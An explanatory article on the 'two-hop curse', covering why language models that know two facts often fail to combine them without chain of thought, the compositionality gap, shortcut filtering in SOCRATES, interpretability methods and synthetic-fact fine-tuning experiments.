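# The two-hop curse: why language models that know two facts often cannot combine them

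## What does it mean to know two facts and fail to combine them?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text one piece at a time from a very large body of writing, and it picks up facts during this training. A capable model will answer correctly when asked who performed the song "Imagine" (John Lennon) or who John Lennon's spouse was (Yoko Ono). Yet the same model may get "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" wrong if it has to reply at once. It usually gets the answer right if it may first write out that the performer is John Lennon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) introduces the problem with this example.

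A two-hop question is one whose answer requires the model to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. The first hop leads from Imagine to John Lennon, and the second from John Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each fact as a triplet, here (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), and treat each relation as a function, so that the whole question becomes

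$$\text{spouse}(\text{performer}(\text{Imagine})) = \text{Yoko Ono}.$$

A function has to return a single value, but Lennon married twice, so the example works only under the paper's convention of taking the best-known answer when there are several.

Researchers study this failure for two practical reasons, to oversee models and to correct their stored knowledge. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes down, and Balesni and colleagues ask how much a model could work out without writing anything. If it could not combine even two facts silently, complicated plans would probably have to appear in its text. Yang and colleagues raise the second concern. A model that has memorised "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" as a separate item will keep giving the old answer after someone corrects one of the two underlying facts.

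### How a model turns a question into an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The split varies between models. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

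In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) picture the hidden states as a grid, with a column for each token, a row for each layer and the input at the bottom. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the grid has 34 rows and each cell holds 2,560 numbers. Larger models tend to have more rows. Llama 3 has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version.

Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between columns, but a token position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works inside a single column. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as a two-layer network that processes each token position independently. Very roughly, attention brings the parts of a question together and the MLPs supply what the model has memorised. Part of the evidence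 for that division comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In its experiments, hidden states at the last token of a subject's name had a decisive effect on the recall of a fact about that subject. In the early layers, that effect vanished when the experimenters disconnected the MLPs.

"Lookup" is shorthand for a computation that uses the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Some of these weights turn a vector that represents John Lennon, together with a request for a spouse, into a vector that favours Yoko Ono. A transformer has no table with a row for Lennon. "Knowing" is also shorthand. Here, a model knows a fact if it correctly answers a question about that fact alone.

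After the top layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass and produces one new token. For a longer reply, the program appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

### Why the first hop has to come first

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to make both hops in one forward pass, because the next token should begin the name Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this can happen. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon, which is possible because that position has access to the preceding words "the performer of". In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token,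 "is". In the later layers, the hidden state there comes to encode Yoko Ono.

The route works only in that order, because each layer acts once and passes its result upwards. In the grid, information can travel only up and to the right. Balesni and colleagues suppose that the weights linking Imagine to Lennon sit in layer 20 and those linking Lennon to Ono sit in layer 10. By the time layer 20 has produced "John Lennon", layer 10 has already run, on vectors that did not yet represent him. The direct question "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" causes no difficulty, because the name enters at the bottom of the grid and reaches layer 10 in time.

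A model may store a fact in more than one place, so it may still be able to combine some pairs of facts despite bad ordering. The argument shows what any successful forward pass must do, but experiments are needed to determine whether bad ordering explains the failures that researchers observe.

Writing out the intermediate answer removes the constraint. Once the model has produced the words "John Lennon", they become part of the input to the next forward pass and pass through every layer, so it no longer matters that the second fact is stored in a lower layer than the first. This takes extra computation, one forward pass for each token of intermediate text. Intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer is called chain of thought. In latent composition, the model instead combines the two stored facts inside the network without writing out an intermediate step.

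### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Researchers can put the Imagine question to a model under quite different conditions, and success under one says little about success under another.

In the easiest case, the prompt contains both facts: "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono. The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model still has to connect the sentences, but it doesn't have to recall either fact from its weights. Attention can access both facts at once, and Balesni and colleagues suggest this is why composition is easier here.

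In the harder case, the model sees only the question and must answer immediately. It has to recall both facts from its weights, and the bridge entity appears nowhere in the text. The facts may be natural, which means the model learned them in pretraining, its first and largest round of training, or synthetic, which means an experimenter invented them and taught them to the model. A semi-synthetic chain has one fact of each kind. "Failure to combine" properly refers to this setting, which takes some care to enforce because chat models tend to reason in writing unless something stops them. Balesni and colleagues instruct the model to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) recast the question as a blank to fill in and discard any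 reply that still spells out the intermediate step.

If the experimenter keeps the facts in the weights but permits chain of thought, the model can look up the two facts one at a time. This condition serves as a control. A model that succeeds with chain of thought and fails without it has both facts, can retrieve each one and can interpret the question, but cannot combine the facts inside the network.

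### The compositionality gap

The standard measure of the failure is the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, credit it to Ofir Press and colleagues, who reported such a gap in the GPT-3 family of models in 2022. It counts only the questions whose single facts the model knows, and asks what share of them it still gets wrong:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}$$

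Suppose a test has 100 two-hop questions. For 80 of them, the model answers both single questions correctly, and it answers 48 of those 80 in combined form. It fails on the other 32, so the gap is 32/80, or 40%. The gap excludes the remaining 20 questions because the model lacks at least one of the facts it would need to combine. Dividing the 32 failures by all 100 questions would give 32%, but that figure would fall if the model knew fewer facts, even if it were no better at combining them.

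Raw two-hop accuracy, the share of all two-hop questions that a model gets right, is a different measure and can rank models in the opposite order. The table compares the model just described (A) with two other invented models, assuming that each answers a two-hop question correctly only when it knows both facts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
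| Both single facts known | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| Two-hop answer also right | 48 | 45 | 60 |
| Raw two-hop accuracy | 48% | 45% | 60% |
| Compositionality gap | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Model B has the lowest raw accuracy but is by far the best at combining the facts it knows. Model C beats A by twelve points on raw accuracy only because it knows more facts; it fails to combine known facts at the same rate as A. A claim that larger models are "better at two-hop questions" can therefore mean either that they know more facts or that they are better at combining the facts they know.

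The gap also has a weakness as a way to compare models, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. The 50 pairs B knows may be the easy ones. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions whose single facts every model knows.

### Chance, guesses and shortcuts

A model can also answer correctly without combining facts. Chance level is the accuracy it would reach if its answers did not depend on which song the question names. If a test has 50 possible spouses, all equally common, random guessing scores 2%. If one name is the correct answer to a tenth of the questions, a model that always gives that name scores 10%.

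Accuracy near chance can hide partial success, because a model may raise the probability of "Yoko Ono" without making it the top choice. Balesni and colleagues checked for this using the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers randomly shuffled among the questions. If the two losses are equal, the model's predictions carry no information about which answer belongs to which question. They found equal losses for pairs of synthetic facts that the model had learned from separate documents, a failure called the two-hop curse.

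Performance above chance does not prove composition, because a model may take a shortcut, which is a way to the right answer that skips the bridge entity. The question about Imagine is a doubtful test for this reason. Writing about the song mentions Yoko Ono so often that a model could link the two directly, without involving Lennon as the performer. Biran and colleagues screen for shortcuts by giving the model two incomplete prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If either one produces Yoko Ono, they drop the question for that model.

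Yang and colleagues apply such screening to what they call latent composability, the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both single facts. Before any exclusions, this is one minus the gap, or 60% for Model A. Their procedure then removes questions that the model still answers correctly when the prompt no longer identifies the first entity. If this removed 10 of Model A's 48 correct answers, the model would have 38 correct out of 70. Its composability would fall to about 54%, and the gap would rise from 40% to about 46%.

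### Two ways to look inside

Scores alone cannot tell whether a model that answered "Yoko Ono" passed through John Lennon on the way. The logit lens is a method for reading a hidden state partway up the stack. It applies the unembedding step, which normally runs only after the last layer, to an intermediate layer, and so gives the words that the model would predict if it stopped there. To see whether the first hop has happened, Yang and colleagues take the hidden state $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ after layer $l$, at the last token of "the performer of Imagine", and compute

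$$\log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^{l})\,W_U\right)_{\text{John}}.$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the first token of the bridge entity's name. A higher value suggests stronger recall of Lennon, though "John" begins many other names. More fundamentally, Zahedi and colleagues stress that the lens may show a word that plays no part in the answer, and may miss information that does because it can't be read as a word.

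Patching tests cause and effect by replacing some of a model's internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. For example, one could run "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", where the performer is Beyoncé and the answer is Jay-Z, and save the hidden state at "Halo" after some layer. One could then run the Imagine prompt, replacing the state at "Imagine" after the same layer with the saved one. If the answer changes to Jay-Z, the state at that position and layer was enough to redirect the answer. If the model still answers Yoko Ono, the information that determined the answer was elsewhere, perhaps because attention had already carried it to the last token. A changed answer does not by itself show that the saved state encoded Beyoncé, since a state from the lowest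 layers might encode only the song title, with both hops still to come. Experimenters therefore repeat the replacement over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

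## How often do models fail to combine facts they learned in pretraining?

Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose single facts it knows. They tested GPT-3, an older family of OpenAI models, mainly on Compositional Celebrities, a set of questions that join a fact about a famous person to a fact about a country or a year. Some ask for the capital of the person's native country, and others for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the person's birth year. GPT-3's gap was roughly 40%, and it was no smaller for the larger versions. Press and colleagues also hand-wrote Bamboogle, a smaller set of questions that a search engine got wrong.

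A prompting method called self-ask reduced the failures. Following worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a follow-up question, such as which country the person comes from, and answers it before answering the original question. This worked better than ordinary chain of thought, but both methods put the bridge entity into the text, so the gain isn't evidence of better latent composition.

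Press and colleagues' assumption that their questions would be new to the models turned out to be poor. They had expected this because hardly anyone has reason to write down the international calling code of a particular actor's native country.

### Right answers without composition

Yang and colleagues looked for the Compositional Celebrities questions in Dolma, a public collection of more than four billion documents for training language models. For 85.3% of the questions, the person and the answer appear together in at least one document. The figure is 100% for questions about capitals and 97.4% for calling codes, but 20.5% for questions that ask for the country's name in Urdu.

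Such co-occurrence allows the same kind of shortcut as going straight from Imagine to Yoko Ono. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to retrieve her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But the United States is also Johansson's native country, so a model could answer correctly from that association without retrieving 1984.

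*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) examined this source of error with 3,000 chains of two, three or four facts. It counted how often each chain's first entity and final answer appear together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, and found that direct links between the two are associated with high counts.

Shortcuts are sometimes detectable because the model answers the combined question correctly but gets one of the single questions wrong. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which altered models' internal states to see what their answers depended on, direct recall of this kind has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions. The compositionality gap excludes cases where the model gets a single question wrong. But a model that knows both facts can also take the shortcut, and the gap then wrongly counts its answer as a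 successful combination. This makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the true figure for GPT-3 was probably above 40%.

The 85.3% is not an estimate of how many right answers came from shortcuts, though. A model may learn nothing usable from a single shared document among billions, and a model that has a shortcut available may still combine the facts.

A model can also get a two-hop question right by guessing a common answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress born in 1921. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year she was born, a model correctly named Albert Einstein. But it also named Einstein when the researchers removed her from the prompt, leaving "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", because he is a likely completion for any sentence about that prize.

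### A test that tries to close the shortcuts

To measure composition with less interference of this kind, Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 questions. They began by joining pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 100,000 questions. They avoided facts that change over time, including who is married to whom, which rules out the question about Imagine. They also avoided questions whose subject and answer people often mention together, such as a novel and the creator of its main character. Another rule excludes cases where the host country is also the person's native country, so their own example about Scarlett Johansson would not qualify.

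A model can guess the bridge entity from some names alone. It needs no knowledge of the University of Washington to guess that it is in the United States. The researchers therefore asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess countries from names alone, and dropped a question if either model guessed correctly. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passed this screening because neither model guessed her country.

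The main filter removed any question whose first entity and answer appeared together in even one document, under any of their recorded names. The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues used six public collections as a stand-in, with about 4.8 billion distinct documents in total. About 32,000 questions remained. The researchers then cut down the number of questions with a year as the bridge, which heavily outnumbered the others, leaving 7,232 questions overall. They screen for guesses later, separately for each model, because different models make different guesses.

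Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on the resulting questions. Without writing out the intermediate step, GPT-4o correctly answered 438 questions, or 7.6% of those that counted for it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. In terms of the compositionality gap, GPT-4o without chain of thought failed to combine more than nine in ten of the pairs of facts it knew. Both models date from 2024, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

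To see how much the precautions lowered the score, the researchers assembled a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types, left out the filters, and counted every right answer on known facts as a success. Scores were about three times higher on average, and every model did better. Shortcuts are the obvious explanation, but obscurity may also contribute. A person whose name never appears in the same document as the answer is likely to be fairly obscure, and models may have learned facts about obscure people less well, even when they can state them. Because the comparison changed both the questions and the scoring rules, it can't show which precaution mattered most.

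The contrast with chain of thought is easier to interpret, because the questions and the facts stay the same. Models almost never missed a question with chain of thought that they had answered correctly without it. Yang and colleagues also told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally", with a hint about which intermediate fact to use, but it scored 6.1%, which is no improvement. When the same model failed with chain of thought, it had written down the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases, so the second hop rarely failed once the right name was in the text.

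### Why the kind of bridge matters so much

Results vary enormously by type of question, which the overall scores don't show. The table gives the share of known pairs that the two best models combined without chain of thought.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

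A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. In one success, a model asked about the Royal University of Law and Economics correctly named the Cambodian anthem, "Nokor Reach". A typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain university opened. One model could give the year Nyenrode Business University opened (1946) and the winner of the 1946 literature prize (Hermann Hesse), but it answered the combined question with Albert Camus.

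Year questions make up 96% of the dataset, so the overall score mostly reflects them. If GPT-4o faced equal numbers of usable country and year questions, its total would be about 45%. Both 7.6% and 45% depend on the mix of questions, so neither is a general rate at which GPT-4o combines facts. The mix in SOCRATES results largely from the co-occurrence filter, which removed most of the country questions because people, countries and facts about those countries often appear in the same documents.

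The high scores on country questions don't seem to depend on co-occurrences that the filter missed. Yang and colleagues checked by searching Google for each first entity and answer together, which extended the search from 4.8 billion documents to roughly 400 billion. So few questions survived this check that they could calculate scores for only five models, and those scores fell by an average of 3% of their previous value. The screening of names also makes it unlikely that the models merely guessed the country.

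Yang and colleagues suggest that models see country facts in combination more often during pretraining. A text about a foreign university may well mention another fact about its country, and thousands of such texts about other universities could teach a model to make this kind of connection. They call this an untested hypothesis because the support for it came from fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after pretraining. A later controlled experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) makes it more plausible. A model with 97% accuracy on single facts still could not combine them for individuals who had never appeared in a context that combined facts.

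Many year questions may fail because the first hop never produces a clear representation of the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues took hidden states from Mistral 7B, a small open model, at the end of phrases like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". They inserted each state into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents, and checked whether the bridge entity appeared in the output. Countries appeared more often than years. The method gives only a lower bound on how often the states represent the bridge entity, because a state can encode a year in a form that this prompt doesn't draw out.

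Another weakness of the comparison between countries and years is that, in SOCRATES, the type of bridge determines what the second hop can be. Country questions end with an anthem, a numerical country code or a founding date, while year questions end with a prizewinner or the host of an event. Prizewinners might be hard for a model to recall from any indirect description, whatever the bridge. Separating the two influences would require varying the bridge while keeping the second relation fixed, which natural facts rarely allow, since a year has no national anthem, for example.

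### How firmly does the model know the single facts?

All these measurements count a fact as known if the model answers one question about it correctly. A model that gives the right date for one wording of a question and the wrong date for another could pass that test if it got the first wording. If it then failed the combined question, its unreliable recall would be miscounted as a failure to combine facts.

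Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, address this with what they call a double gate. The model must answer correctly across several paraphrases of a question about each fact. It must also answer each sub-question correctly on its own, in the form in which the combined question needs it. Only then does the combined question count, and the share that the model still gets wrong is the residual failure:

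$$R(d) = \frac{\text{questions with } d \text{ facts that pass both gates, answered wrongly}}{\text{questions with } d \text{ facts that pass both gates}}$$

Of the questions that passed the sub-question test, 15% to 44% failed the paraphrase test, depending on the model. Including these questions raised the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. So part of the ordinary compositionality gap comes from unreliable knowledge of the individual facts, but in these models most of the failures remain after those questions are removed.

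This experiment tests an ability related to two-hop reasoning, but its questions are not strictly two-hop. All 390 concern the dates of historical events. In the simplest, the model must say which of two events came first, such as the invention of the telephone or powered flight. It needs both dates, but it can recall them independently and then compare them, so there is no bridge entity. The standard prompt also invites one to four sentences of reasoning, so most of the results show how well models combine known facts when they can reason briefly in writing.

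Three models knew the individual facts about equally well, scoring 88% to 90% on the paraphrase test, but on the two-event questions Qwen3-8B made no errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed on 47%. *Composition Collapse* highlights this spread in its abstract, but the samples are tiny (0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19). In a larger test in the appendix, with 360 questions per model, Qwen3 again made no errors, while Qwen2.5 failed on 11% and DeepHermes-3 on only 16%. On a harder set of short questions, Qwen3 failed on about 3% and the others on 40% to 50%. The difference between the models seems real, but its size depends heavily on the questions.

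Off-the-shelf models differ in many ways, so Yu and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same questions. Before training, it failed on about 70% of the questions that needed four dates. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, cut the failure rate to 24.5%. Training the model to imitate correct answers left the rate at 64%, and training it to imitate written reasoning as well raised it to 77%. The model's knowledge of the individual dates barely changed, so training can greatly change how well a model combines facts without much changing which facts it knows.

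Longer chain of thought repaired most of the remaining failures. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it may write thousands of tokens before answering. Switching it on fixed 23 of 32 failures: 13 of 18 on questions with four dates, 7 of 10 with six, and 3 of 4 with eight. When Yu and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to give only an answer, without reasoning, accuracy on questions that had passed the checks fell from 26% to 20%. The share of replies in which the model declined to answer rose from 3% to 25%. Some apparent failures to combine facts are therefore refusals to answer, which can't be distinguished from wrong answers if a test scores only right and wrong.

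The measured failure rates are probably too high. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from their supplementary tests and attributed 28% to formatting or scoring problems. They also used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark the answers, and in a sample of 225 replies it accepted only a little over half of those that a human marker judged correct.

### Two routes at once inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

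In tests of this sort, researchers infer the route from the model's answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to observe the route directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. The bridge entity is Texas.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features. A feature is a unit of internal activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, they could trace how each feature raised or lowered the activity of others, and draw the result as a graph.

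In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin", which is the two-hop route with Texas as the bridge entity. The Dallas features also connect directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside composition.

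Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unaffected. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so the answer would not have changed in this way if the model had relied on the direct association alone. The model must also have used the bridge entity.

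The swap doesn't show how much each of the two routes contributes, or what the model would do if the Texas route were missing. It also concerns only one prompt, about extremely familiar places. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories describe the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model much smaller than Haiku, with a step through Texas alongside direct paths from Dallas to Austin. They add that such a graph records what a model did with one prompt and can't directly reveal a general procedure that the model would apply to others.

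Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so SOCRATES would exclude the question, even though Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in answering it. Filtering out questions whose entities co-occur removes some true successes along with the false ones, and answers alone don't reveal which are which. The low SOCRATES scores measure how well models combine facts when no shortcut is available, but they don't establish that models skip the bridge entity whenever a shortcut exists.

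### What natural facts leave open

If a first entity and an answer never share a document, a model that knows both facts must have learned them from different documents. The country results in SOCRATES are therefore evidence that large models can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps. For models with secret training data, this conclusion depends on how well the public collections match the data the models were actually trained on.

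Yang and colleagues could remove that uncertainty for one model, OLMo 7B, because its developers released its entire training record and hundreds of snapshots taken during training. OLMo knew both single facts at some stage, and did not seem to be guessing, for 110 questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered 13 of these combined questions correctly at some stage, and for 12 of them it had learned both single facts beforehand. That order would be expected if the model built the combined answer from the two facts. However, a question counted as answered if just one of 557 snapshots got it right, so the model may sometimes have been right by luck.

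Natural facts can show that latent composition happens and that it is much less reliable than composition with chain of thought. They are poorly suited to showing why one pair of facts combines and another doesn't, because researchers can't control how often the model saw each fact in pretraining, in how many different wordings, or whether it saw other texts that make the same two steps for other people or places. These factors also vary together. Countries differ from years in all of them, and probably in others that nobody has measured.

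An experimenter who invents the facts can set each of these conditions separately. A fictional person does not appear in the pretraining data, so the model has no existing association between that person and the answer. The experimenter can also choose whether to put the two facts in one document or two, and whether to include any examples that chain them. The drawback is that the model usually has to learn invented facts through fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues chose natural facts partly because earlier work had found that fine-tuning can increase false statements and leave a model less able to use what it has learned.

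## Can a model combine two facts it learned in separate documents?

Balesni and colleagues tested this with facts about made-up people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. If a model can say where Russ's spouse was born, and no training example mentioned Russ and Showing together, it must have combined the two facts.

### One couple, four questions

The experiment used 693 triplets like this one, each made of two spouses and a birthplace. The researchers named the people and cities with ordinary English words, such as View, Walking and Crystal, so that each name would be a single token for Llama 3.

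For each triplet, the researchers wrote four questions with answers. The first asks who Russ is married to, and the second asks where Hay was born. The third asks in which city Russ's spouse was born, with an answer that names Hay before the city. The fourth asks the same question, but its answer is just the city, "Showing". Templates produced 30 wordings of each question and answer, since a model trained on a single wording may memorise the sentence without being able to use the fact. Each question with its answer is a separate training document, so the marriage and the birthplace can appear together only in a two-hop example.

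Not every triplet came with two-hop examples. The researchers split the triplets into two groups:

| Triplets | Questions used in training | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated | All four, in 30 wordings | 54,000 |
| 243 undemonstrated | The two single facts, in 30 wordings | 14,580 |
| 693 in total | | 68,580 |

In the demonstrated triplets, the model sees a two-hop question answered immediately 13,500 times. These triplets can't serve as a test, because the model could memorise that the birthplace of Russ's spouse is Showing as a third fact. The test therefore uses the other 243 triplets. If Russ belongs to that group, the model reads 30 times whom Russ married and 30 times where Hay was born, but it first sees the combined question in the test.

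Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in this way, with a single pass through the data for each. Each test question came with 20 worked examples from the training data. When Llama and Qwen had to answer immediately, the researchers blocked every token that was not part of a possible answer. This kept the two models from rambling or refusing, so a refusal could not be counted as a failure to combine facts, as may have happened in the tests on historical dates.

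### The result without chain of thought

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but the researchers tested this with the same questions they had used in training, so these scores alone would show little more than memorized sentences. However, the models also did well on the 243 new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. This requires a model to produce Hay's name in answer to a question it has never seen and then use the name to find the city, so it must know the facts in a form it can use.

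Surprisingly, GPT-4o did worse with chain of thought than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service is the cause, because other researchers had found that GPT-4o generalised less well than GPT-4o-mini from facts taught through it.

Without chain of thought, all four models answered such questions about new couples at chance level, even after training on the 13,500 demonstrations. This result gave the two-hop curse its name.

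Stronger evidence comes from comparing the loss on the correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones. For questions $q_i$ with correct answers $a_i$, the two quantities are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid q_i), \qquad L_{\text{shuffled}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_{\pi(i)} \mid q_i),$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering that gives each question some other question's answer.

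If a model spreads its probability evenly over 243 possible cities, it will get about one question right by luck, and its loss will be $\log 243$, or about 5.5. If partial composition lets it rule out half of the cities for each person, it will get about two questions right, which is too few to distinguish from luck. But its loss on the correct answers will fall by $\log 2$, or about 0.7, while its loss on the shuffled answers will not.

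In Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. The models' outputs therefore showed no partial progress toward the answer, and there was no sign that more training of the same kind would help. The same check was not possible for the two OpenAI models, so the only evidence for them is accuracy. The losses also don't show whether a model internally identified Hay as Russ's spouse but then failed to use the result.

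The choice of training examples doesn't seem to explain the failure. Leaving out the examples with written reasoning made Llama much worse at answering with chain of thought, and it stayed at chance without chain of thought. Leaving out all the two-hop examples gave the same result. Two attempts to fix the problem more directly also failed. One stored the first and second facts in different layers, in the order that composition requires, and the other rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in its hidden states.

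### When both facts share a document

However, Balesni and colleagues found that models could answer the two-hop question without chain of thought when they learned from the same training document that Russ married Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They also tested what happens when other text separates the two facts, because facts in the same real document are rarely in adjacent sentences.

Llama did about as well when the text between the two facts described the couple's heights and their shared love of climbing. Facts about other couples lowered its accuracy more. When the document first listed the spouses of Russ and three other people, and then each spouse's birthplace, accuracy fell but remained above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy dropped to chance, although the loss on the correct answers was still lower than the loss on random ones.

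The researchers count this as latent two-hop reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. Training can build this link because the model can attend to Russ's name when it learns to predict "Showing" at the end of such a document. The experiment itself would then have created a shortcut like the one from Imagine to Yoko Ono. In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues gave this as the reason facts that appear together cause no difficulty.

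The results with other couples don't show which of the two explanations is right. A model that had learned only which names occur together could narrow the answer to four cities in a document with four couples, and to eleven in a document with eleven. It would beat chance among all the cities in the experiment, and its advantage would shrink as the number of couples grew, which is roughly the observed pattern. A better baseline would be the other cities in the same document. If models named the right city much more often than each of those, they would have learned which names go together within the document, though they could still have learned a direct link between the person and the city.

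Either way, the experiment supports Yang and colleagues' decision to remove every question whose first entity and answer share a document. The models could answer combined questions when the two facts appeared in the same document, but not when the same kind of facts appeared in separate documents.

Models also succeeded in the easiest condition, where the prompt states both facts. This shows that they can identify "Russ's spouse" and can handle a city named Showing.

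### When one of the facts is real

The most important exception involves facts that never appear in the same document. Balesni and colleagues taught models a synthetic fact linking a fictional person to a real thing, for example that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. They then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The models had to learn the first fact in fine-tuning but already knew the second, who created Python, from pretraining.

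As with the invented couples, no training document contains both facts, so the model can't have memorised the combined answer. A correct answer could still be a lucky guess, so the researchers again compared the model's loss on the correct answers with its loss on shuffled answers.

They built 17 datasets of this kind, with a different sort of real entity in each. Some of the questions ask for a year, such as the year of a discovery or of a structure's completion. Without chain of thought, the models answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly on average. That seems low, but the models didn't know all the facts. They recalled over 99% of the first hops, which they had just learned, but only about 65% of the second hops. A model that combined every pair of facts it knew would therefore score about

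$$0.99 \times 0.65 \approx 64\%.$$

Against that ceiling, 20% means that the models combined roughly three in ten of the pairs they knew, a compositionality gap of about 70%. For two synthetic facts in separate documents, the gap is close to 100%. The 70% estimate assumes that the correct answers came from pairs the models knew, so any lucky guesses would make the true gap larger. It also hides large differences between the datasets, because accuracy and loss depended heavily on the kind of entity.

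*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a rerun of this benchmark with the original training conversations, prompts and scoring. One fictional person in the benchmark works at a real bridge, and the two-hop question asks about a property of that bridge. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model answered 17% of 1,380 such questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 11%, while both could answer about two-thirds of the second hops. By the same calculation, the models combined about a quarter and a sixth of the pairs they knew, respectively. The rerun therefore reproduced the partial success, but at a lower rate, and the models still failed to combine most pairs.

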